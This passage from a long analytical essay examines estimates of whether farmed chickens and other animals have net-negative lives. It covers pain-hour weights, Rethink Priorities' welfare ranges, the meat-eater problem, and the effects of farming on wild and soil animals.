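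Grilo left out breeders, which have much worse lives than the broilers they produce. Producers restrict the feed of fast-growing breeders to keep them healthy enough to reproduce, and the Welfare Footprint Institute estimates that hunger alone causes each female at least 2,000 hours of disabling pain and 4,170 hours of hurtful pain. Over a life of about 58 weeks, those hours come to roughly −2.4 AQALYs per year under Grilo's formula with Grilo's weights, and −1.1 with Duffy's. But as with Norwood's scores, there are too few breeders to change the average much. Including them would lower the average for conventional chicken from −1.29 to about −1.37.

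When Grilo made the calculation, the Institute had no comparable estimates of hours in pain for pigs or cattle. When asked about these animals, Grilo guessed that pigs have negative lives under Grilo's own weights, that cows' lives could be negative or positive, and that grass-fed cows have positive lives under both sets of weights.

### The later revisions

A few weeks later, Grilo (2024), in *Cost-effectiveness of corporate campaigns for chicken welfare*, tried to correct for harms missing from the Institute's hours. Cynthia Schuck-Paim, the Institute's research director, had explained that the hours left out 11 welfare problems for broilers and their breeders and 17 for laying hens and their breeders, and that these problems were worse in conventional systems. Grilo therefore multiplied the hours by 1.5 for conventional systems, guessing that the Institute had captured two thirds of the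 pain, and by 1.25 for reformed broilers and cage-free hens. The estimates fell to −2.27 for conventional broilers, −1.69 for caged hens, −0.333 for cage-free hens and −0.161 for reformed broilers.

Grilo (2026) adjusted the hours again in *Consider advocating for furnished cages instead of cage-free aviaries?* after further comments from Schuck-Paim. The new estimates were −1.79 for caged hens, −1.09 for hens in furnished cages and −0.798 for cage-free hens. The estimate for cage-free hens is now six times as far below zero as the original, although Grilo never changed the weights. Correcting the hours for omitted harms was reasonable, and it makes a net-negative life more likely for cage-free hens and reformed broilers. But the size of the correction is a guess, so the new figures are not much more reliable than the old ones.

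The hours also create a problem in the opposite direction. The caged hen's four grades of pain add up to about 11,150 hours, far more than she is awake, because several harms can hurt her at once. If her breastbone aches for an hour while she is also frustrated at being unable to forage, the formula counts two hours of pain and subtracts two hours of pleasant time. Two simultaneous pains may be twice as bad as one, but they can take away only one hour of pleasant time.

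### What an hour without pain is worth

The least supported step in Grilo's calculation is the value of pleasant time. Grilo counted 3,356 hours as pleasant by assuming that a hen feels good whenever she is awake and not in serious pain, though nobody observed this. Grilo then assumed that a pleasant hour is as good as an hour of hurtful pain is bad. With the Duffy-based weights, a pleasant hour is worth 0.164 of a healthy one, so a bird that never felt any pain would average 0.11 AQALYs per year. Duffy's guesses were about pain, so someone could accept them and still think a pain-free hour is worth much more.

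For cage-free hens, a small change in the value given to pleasant time can make the total positive. With the Duffy-based weights, their lives become net-positive once a pleasant hour is worth more than about 0.19 of a fully healthy one. For caged hens, the threshold is 0.88. Even that is too favorable to cages, because two thirds of a caged hen's pleasant hours come from the 20 weeks before she starts laying, a period for which the Institute estimated no pain. In the laying phase alone, her life is net-negative with either set of weights, even if every pleasant hour is as good as a fully healthy one. If pain-free time is instead counted as neutral, any life with some pain in it is net-negative.

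The Institute has begun to work on this. It has defined four grades of pleasure (satisfaction, joy, euphoria and bliss), and in its call for collaborators, *Contribute to the Welfare Footprint of the Egg*, it promised to estimate the intensity, duration and prevalence of positive as well as negative experiences. The resulting book, *The Welfare Footprint of the Egg*, involves more than 60 scientists and covers hens, breeders and male chicks from hatchery to slaughter, but the Institute still listed it as forthcoming in early December 2026. Estimates of hours of pleasure would replace one of Grilo's assumptions with evidence, though someone would still have to decide how much weight to give an hour of joy.

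### Where the pain weights come from

The pain weights are guesses too. Before this calculation, Grilo had cut the weight of disabling pain from 100 to 10. With the old weight, the caged hen would have scored about −4.2 instead of −0.908. The economist Julian Jamison had also pointed out before the calculation that fairly small changes to such guesses could turn estimates of farmed animals' lives from negative to positive.

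The largest disagreement is about excruciating pain, which Grilo weights about a thousand times as heavily as Duffy does. With Grilo's other weights, cage-free hens would average about +0.21 without their 2.4 minutes of excruciating pain. On the original hours, their lives would be net-positive if excruciating pain were given any weight below about 61,000. The result could also be net-positive or net-negative depending on which value is used from the Institute's range of 1.2 to 3.6 minutes.

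A weight of 100,000 for excruciating pain is hard to reconcile with how people seem to feel about their lives. Early descriptions of the method give cluster headaches as an example of such pain. With Grilo's weights, one hour of it cancels more than 11 years of healthy life, so eight one-hour attacks would outweigh a long and otherwise happy life. Presumably many people who have had more attacks than that are glad to be alive. They could be mistaken about their own welfare, or only the peak of an attack may count as excruciating, but as it stands the example is evidence against the weight. With the Duffy-based weights, the same hour cancels about four days of healthy life, which might well be too little for a pain that drives some people to attempt suicide.

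Rethink Priorities has proposed using attention to cap the weights. If the badness of a pain is proportional to the share of attention it takes up, and annoying pain takes up at least 1%, then excruciating pain can be at most 100 times as bad. Grilo's weights imply a ratio of a million and Duffy's a ratio of about 6,800, so both would be far too high. But it's not obvious why badness should be proportional to attention. Two pains could each take up all of an animal's attention and still differ greatly in how bad they are.

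Ambitious Impact, an organisation that starts new charities, gives survey answers from 77 people 55% of the weight in its estimates of how bad each grade of pain is. Most respondents had ties to effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and Grilo guesses that few if any respondents live with chronic pain. Someone who has never had disabling pain for long is poorly placed to say how many good days would make up for it.

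Grilo has suggested surveying people whose chronic pain regularly reaches the disabling grade. They could say how they would trade the grades of pain and pleasure against each other, which would give weights directly. They could also report how many hours a day they spend in each grade and whether, leaving aside their effect on others, they would prefer not to have been born. With enough answers, researchers could estimate which mixtures of pain and pleasure people consider worse than no life, and compare a hen's mixture with those. This would jointly test the weights and the value given to pleasant time.

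Such a survey would probably miss people who ended their lives because of their pain and people too ill to take part. Respondents would also be thinking about their children, work and plans, which may make a painful life worth living for a person but can't for a hen.

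## Welfare ranges, and whether more meat makes the world worse

Grilo's AQALYs compare a chicken's life with that of a healthy chicken, so they can't show whether a chicken's bad year outweighs a person's good one. That comparison also depends on how large a chicken's welfare range is relative to a human's. The most detailed estimates come from Rethink Priorities' Moral Weight Project, which Bob Fischer led from 2021 to 2023. His team assumed hedonism, and also that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them.

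### How the Moral Weight Project made its estimates

Nobody can directly measure how intensely a pig feels pain, so the project's researchers looked for traits that might accompany intense feeling. Feelings plausibly evolved to help animals learn, compare options and keep track of what is good or bad for them, so an animal that does more of these things may have stronger feelings. The researchers searched the literature on 11 farmed species for over 90 traits, such as reversal learning, the ability to stop a response that used to bring a reward and switch to another. They rated each trait from "likely no" to "likely yes", or marked it "unknown".

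In *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, Duffy describes how the project turned these judgements into numbers. A program simulated each species 10,000 times. In each run, it randomly determined whether the animal had each trait, using probabilities based on the judgements. A "lean yes", for example, meant a probability between 50% and 75%, while every "unknown" was treated as a no. The program then added up the animal's traits, giving five times the weight to those the researchers were most confident about, and compared the sum with that of a human, who has them all.

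Eight models converted these sums into welfare ranges. An animal with half the human sum gets a range of 0.5 on the simplest model but only 0.125 on one that cubes the sums. Another model is based on the idea that thought weakens feeling, so an animal with simple thoughts can have a wider range than a human. A ninth model uses only the number of neurons. The project gave all nine equal weight.

It also adjusted the ranges in two ways. Some animals may have more experience per second than humans do, and how fast a light can flash before it looks steady to them is a rough indicator of this. The project gave this a 28% chance of mattering and scaled the ranges accordingly. It then multiplied them by the probability that the animal is sentient, with a median of 97% for pigs and 90% for chickens. Its study of sentience had not covered shrimp, so the project used an earlier estimate for crabs,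 with a median of 31%.

The table gives the 2023 results as fractions of the human range, alongside the mean estimates from Fischer's later book, *Weighing Animal Welfare*. The project made no estimate for cattle.

| Animal | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Mean in the book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 | 0.44 |
| Chickens | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 | 0.40 |
| Carp | 0 | 0.089 | 0.568 | 0.24 |
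| Shrimp | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 | 0.27 |

The book's figure for shrimp is almost nine times the earlier median, although Fischer's *New Open Access Book* describes the basic method as unchanged. Part of the gap comes from comparing a mean with a median, since the 2023 mean was already 0.19. Even so, no particular number for shrimp deserves much weight.

### How far to trust the ranges

Many people think the estimates are far too high because animals have so few neurons. A human has about 400 times as many as a chicken, so if welfare range were proportional to neuron count, a chicken's would be about 0.002. In a report for the project, Adam Shriver found no good evidence that neuron counts reliably predict the capacities that matter for welfare. Including the neuron model lowers the median for chickens only from 0.368 to 0.327 in Duffy's calculation, but it determines the bottom of the published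 interval. The 5th percentiles for pigs and chickens are their neuron ratios, and without that model they would be 0.199 and 0.086. Someone who rejects this disputed model should therefore have a much narrower interval. In *More animal farming increases animal welfare if soil animals have negative lives*, Grilo prefers a compromise in which welfare range is proportional to the square root of neuron count, which gives a chicken about 0.05.

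Others reject the assumption of hedonism. If knowledge, friendship and achievement also make lives go better, humans can gain and lose more than their pleasures and pains suggest. Rethink Priorities replies that this might cut the animals' ranges by about two thirds, but not by much more, because pleasure and pain matter a lot on most theories of welfare. A chicken would then still have about a tenth of the human range.

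Missing data could make the estimates too low or too high. Counting unknown traits as absent lowers the ranges of animals that scientists have rarely studied. This may be why salmon came out below bees, which Rethink Priorities itself finds implausible. But the literature also contains few findings that an animal lacks a trait, so the ranges could be too high. Rethink Priorities accepts that this might justify a discount of 25% to 50%, but not one of 90%. The scoring itself was fairly careful. When new reviewers checked 15% of the judgements for each kind of animal, they changed a few from "unknown" to "lean yes" but never changed a yes to a no or the reverse.

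Careful scoring doesn't help much if the traits have little to do with intensity. This seems to me the hardest problem for the method, whichever traits it uses.

A pig's ability to switch between tasks does not obviously make a broken leg hurt more, and Rethink Priorities concedes that it has no independent way to check its estimates. Fischer's broad conclusion, that many farmed animals can probably have pains "that aren't that much less intense" than human ones, is easier to defend than the numbers. Rethink Priorities gives only a 65% chance that the vertebrates it studied, if sentient, have welfare ranges within a factor of ten of the human one.

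### Why the neutral point still matters

None of these figures shows whether a chicken's life is net-negative. Even the benefit of a reform depends on where zero welfare falls within the range.

Suppose that human welfare runs from −50 to 50 and a chicken's from −5 to 5. Averting one DALY saves a year of healthy human life, which is worth 50 on this scale. A reform that relieves a quarter of a chicken's possible misery is worth 1.25 a year, or 1.25/50 = 0.025 DALYs. If the chicken's welfare runs from −9 to 1 instead, its range is still 10, but a quarter of its possible misery is now 2.25, and the reform is worth 0.045 DALYs. (Rethink Priorities' post prints 0.225 for a similar case in which human welfare runs from 0 to 100, but its own numbers give 0.0225.)

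When a reader asked how to locate the neutral point for different animals, Fischer agreed that the question was important and "really hard". His team was looking for clues in several places, including the Welfare Footprint Institute's estimates of the hours animals spend in pain.

### The meat-eater problem

The meat-eater problem is the worry that saving or enriching people increases the number of farmed animals, and that the animals' suffering outweighs the benefit. *The Meat Eater Problem*, by the philosopher Michael Plant (2022), develops it from two beliefs that Peter Singer and many others hold: that we must rescue a child drowning in a shallow pond, and that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong because the animals suffer. Nobody is required to rescue a drowning dictator who will go on to torture thousands, because rescuing him would be the greater evil. If an average person's diet causes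 more suffering than their life contains happiness, the same reasoning seems to apply to rescuing an average stranger.

Plant finds this conclusion disturbing and argues only that it is plausible enough for some reasonable people to accept. Plant adds that the conclusion would not straightforwardly permit killing people, because many moral theories treat killing as worse than failing to save, and because killing people would be a terrible way to help animals.

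The calculation starts from an estimate that American chickens live a combined 1.44 billion years or so for each year of production, or about five chicken-years per American. Saving an average American therefore does more harm than good, other things equal, if the chickens are more than a fifth as unhappy as the person is happy. Plant suggests that the chickens might be just as unhappy as the person is happy, because most human hours feel only mildly good while a broiler's life looks stressful throughout and painful towards the end. On that guess, the diet causes unhappiness equal to five times the person's happiness.

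An objection reverses the result only if it reduces the harm by at least 80%. Plant considers several and doubts that any is big enough alone. Friendship, knowledge and similar goods would have to be worth four times as much as happiness in an average life. For a 30-year-old with 40 years left to live, meat grown from cells would have to replace animal farming within eight years. But a combination of objections could be enough if they halved the harm twice and then cut what remains by a fifth, and none of those steps is outlandish.

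Estimates of welfare ranges and time in pain can replace Plant's guess. With Grilo's pain weights, conventional broilers average −1.29 AQALYs per year, and with the Duffy-based weights −0.243. Treating all five chicken-years as broiler-years and using the median range, one year of an American diet costs

5 × 0.332 × 1.29 ≈ 2.1 healthy human years, or

5 × 0.332 × 0.243 ≈ 0.4 healthy human years.

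A healthy person gains one healthy year by living for a year, so the diet outweighs the benefit with Grilo's weights but not with Duffy's. The answer is just as sensitive to the welfare range:

| Chicken's welfare range | Years lost, Grilo's weights | Years lost, Duffy-based weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 (proportional to neurons) | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| 0.05 (square root of neurons) | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| 0.11 (median, cut by two thirds for other goods) | 0.7 | 0.1 |
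| 0.332 (median) | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.869 (95th percentile) | 5.6 | 1.1 |

Most of these combinations leave the total below one year, but they are illustrative and not necessarily equally likely. The table also combines two methods that aren't fully consistent. Multiplying by the welfare range assumes that a chicken's worst state is as far below zero as its healthy state is above it. On that assumption, no chicken could average less than −1, so an average of −1.29 is impossible. Capping the average at −1 lowers the loss from 2.1 years to about 1.7, which is still more than one.

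The result for Americans doesn't apply to the people life-saving charities usually help. Plant considers the argument far less plausible in poorer countries, where people eat much less meat. But people eat more meat as they get richer, so anyone who thinks farmed animals have net-negative lives should value saving lives and reducing poverty somewhat less than they otherwise would, even if both remain clearly good.

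### What one person's purchases change

All this assumes that eating more chicken causes farmers to raise more chickens. A single purchase usually changes nothing, because shops and farms order in bulk. Plant argues that if farmers order chickens in batches of 50, each purchase has a one in 50 chance of triggering an order for 50 more, so on average it adds one. Some philosophers reply that supply chains have enough slack to absorb small changes. Slack could lower the chance for a given shopper, but the chance can't be zero for every shopper, because then farms would produce the same amount even after everyone stopped buying.

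Price changes weaken the effect. When one person gives up chicken, the price falls slightly and others buy a little more. In a draft of their book that Tomasik reviewed, Norwood and Lusk estimated that forgoing a pound of chicken reduces production by 0.76 pounds. They estimated 0.74 pounds for pork, 0.68 for beef and 0.56 for milk, and 0.91 eggs for each egg forgone. If the chicken ratio also holds for added demand, the losses of 2.1 and 0.4 years fall to about 1.6 and 0.3. This correction is small compared with the disagreement over pain weights.

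### Would maximizing welfare favour more intensive farms?

If farmed animals can have lives worth living, the total view has the opposite problem. In a 2026 article in the *Journal of Animal Ethics*, the philosopher Vera Flocke argues that people who want to maximize the total welfare of animals ought to build more intensive farms. Her argument applies the repugnant conclusion to farms, since enough lives barely worth living would outweigh a few blissful ones. Flocke doesn't want anyone to build these farms, and offers the argument as a reason to reject maximizing. She finds a small number of blissful chickens clearly better.

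Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the argument depends on intensively farmed animals having lives worth living. Flocke answered that it requires only that intensive farms with positive welfare be possible. Just as someone who ought to plant an apple tree ought to plant a tree, someone who ought to build intensive farms with positive welfare ought to build intensive farms. The logic is valid, but it doesn't support building the farms that exist now. Flocke also sees little evidence that cage-free hens have net-negative lives. Grilo's estimates for these hens are all negative, but the least negative is so close to zero that they hardly settle the question.

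A more damaging reply is that there are more options than intensive farms and a few happy chickens. Someone maximizing total welfare would look for whatever produces the most welfare from the available land and feed, and a business that selects animals for cheap meat is unlikely to find it. O'Brien suggests that the best population might consist of some small, efficient species, such as mice. If so, the total view doesn't support chicken sheds, but it supports something at least as strange. Other readers were willing to accept Flocke's conclusion because they thought a life above zero is by definition worth having. Still others said they wouldn't act on it because they were uncertain which moral theory is right.

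Flocke agrees that her argument does not settle which campaigns help animals most, and she has supported work to improve conditions on farms herself.

### Better lives or fewer animals

*Farmed animals may have positive lives now or in a few decades?* argues for improving conditions before trying to reduce numbers, since only the value of reducing numbers depends on whether the animals' lives are good or bad overall. Even if chickens' lives are bad today, Grilo thinks they could become good within a few decades in some countries. A project that reduces meat-eating in 30 years, such as research into meat substitutes, might prevent lives worth living. This risk is smaller for campaigns that reduce numbers soon.

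Improving conditions can also change how many animals are farmed. Cage-free hens lay fewer eggs, so farms need more hens. According to the draft that Tomasik reviewed, cage-free eggs involve more total suffering if each cage-free hen suffers at least about two thirds as much as a caged one. She suffers about 15% as much on Grilo's original estimates and about 45% as much on the 2026 revision, so the switch still seems to reduce total suffering, but by a much thinner margin.

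Moritz Stumpe, who works for Animal Advocacy Africa, doubts that we know whether most lives, human or animal, are worth living. People may overrate their own lives, because evolution shaped them to keep striving and memory softens past hardships. Global health charities mostly extend lives, while animal charities more often improve lives or prevent very bad ones, so Stumpe thinks this doubt favours animal charities.

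Stumpe cites tentative estimates that 6% to 10% of people have net-negative lives, though he suspects the true share could be higher. If 10% do, and their lives are as bad as the others' are good, the expected value of saving a life falls by only a fifth. Stumpe acknowledges that doubt about whether lives are good also counts against preventing animals' lives, but he considers the risk of preventing good lives on factory farms very small. Reforms such as moving hens out of cages avoid most of this problem.

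### Wild and soil animals

Farming also changes how many wild animals there are, because it takes up land. Plant leaves this effect out as too uncertain, but admits that the omission may be serious. Tomasik considers the effect on wild animals the most important part of the calculation, especially if insects might be sentient. If most wild animals have net-negative lives, as Tomasik suspects, clearing their habitat for farming could prevent more suffering than the farming causes.

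Grilo tries to quantify this in *More animal farming increases animal welfare if soil animals have negative lives*. Producing a kilogram of chicken adds about 29 days of farmed-animal life but, on Grilo's estimates, removes about 54 million years of life among soil animals, nearly all of them nematodes (microscopic worms). For beef, the figures are about three days and 1.4 billion years. If welfare ranges scale with the square root of neuron numbers, the effect on soil animals is at least 223 times as large as the effect on farmed animals for every animal product Grilo examined. Grilo therefore recommends eating more beef, because it uses the most land.

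The recommendation rests on a guess that soil animals' welfare averages −25% of that of a fully happy soil animal. Grilo can easily imagine that nematodes have positive lives instead, in which case using more land would be harmful. It is also unclear whether nematodes feel anything. Duffy's mean estimate of the probability that a well-studied species is sentient is 6.8%, and the median is 0.4%. Multiplying 223 by 6.8% still gives about 15, so doubts about sentience don't by themselves make the soil animals negligible. But a guess about whether worms enjoy their lives is a very poor reason to eat either more or less beef.
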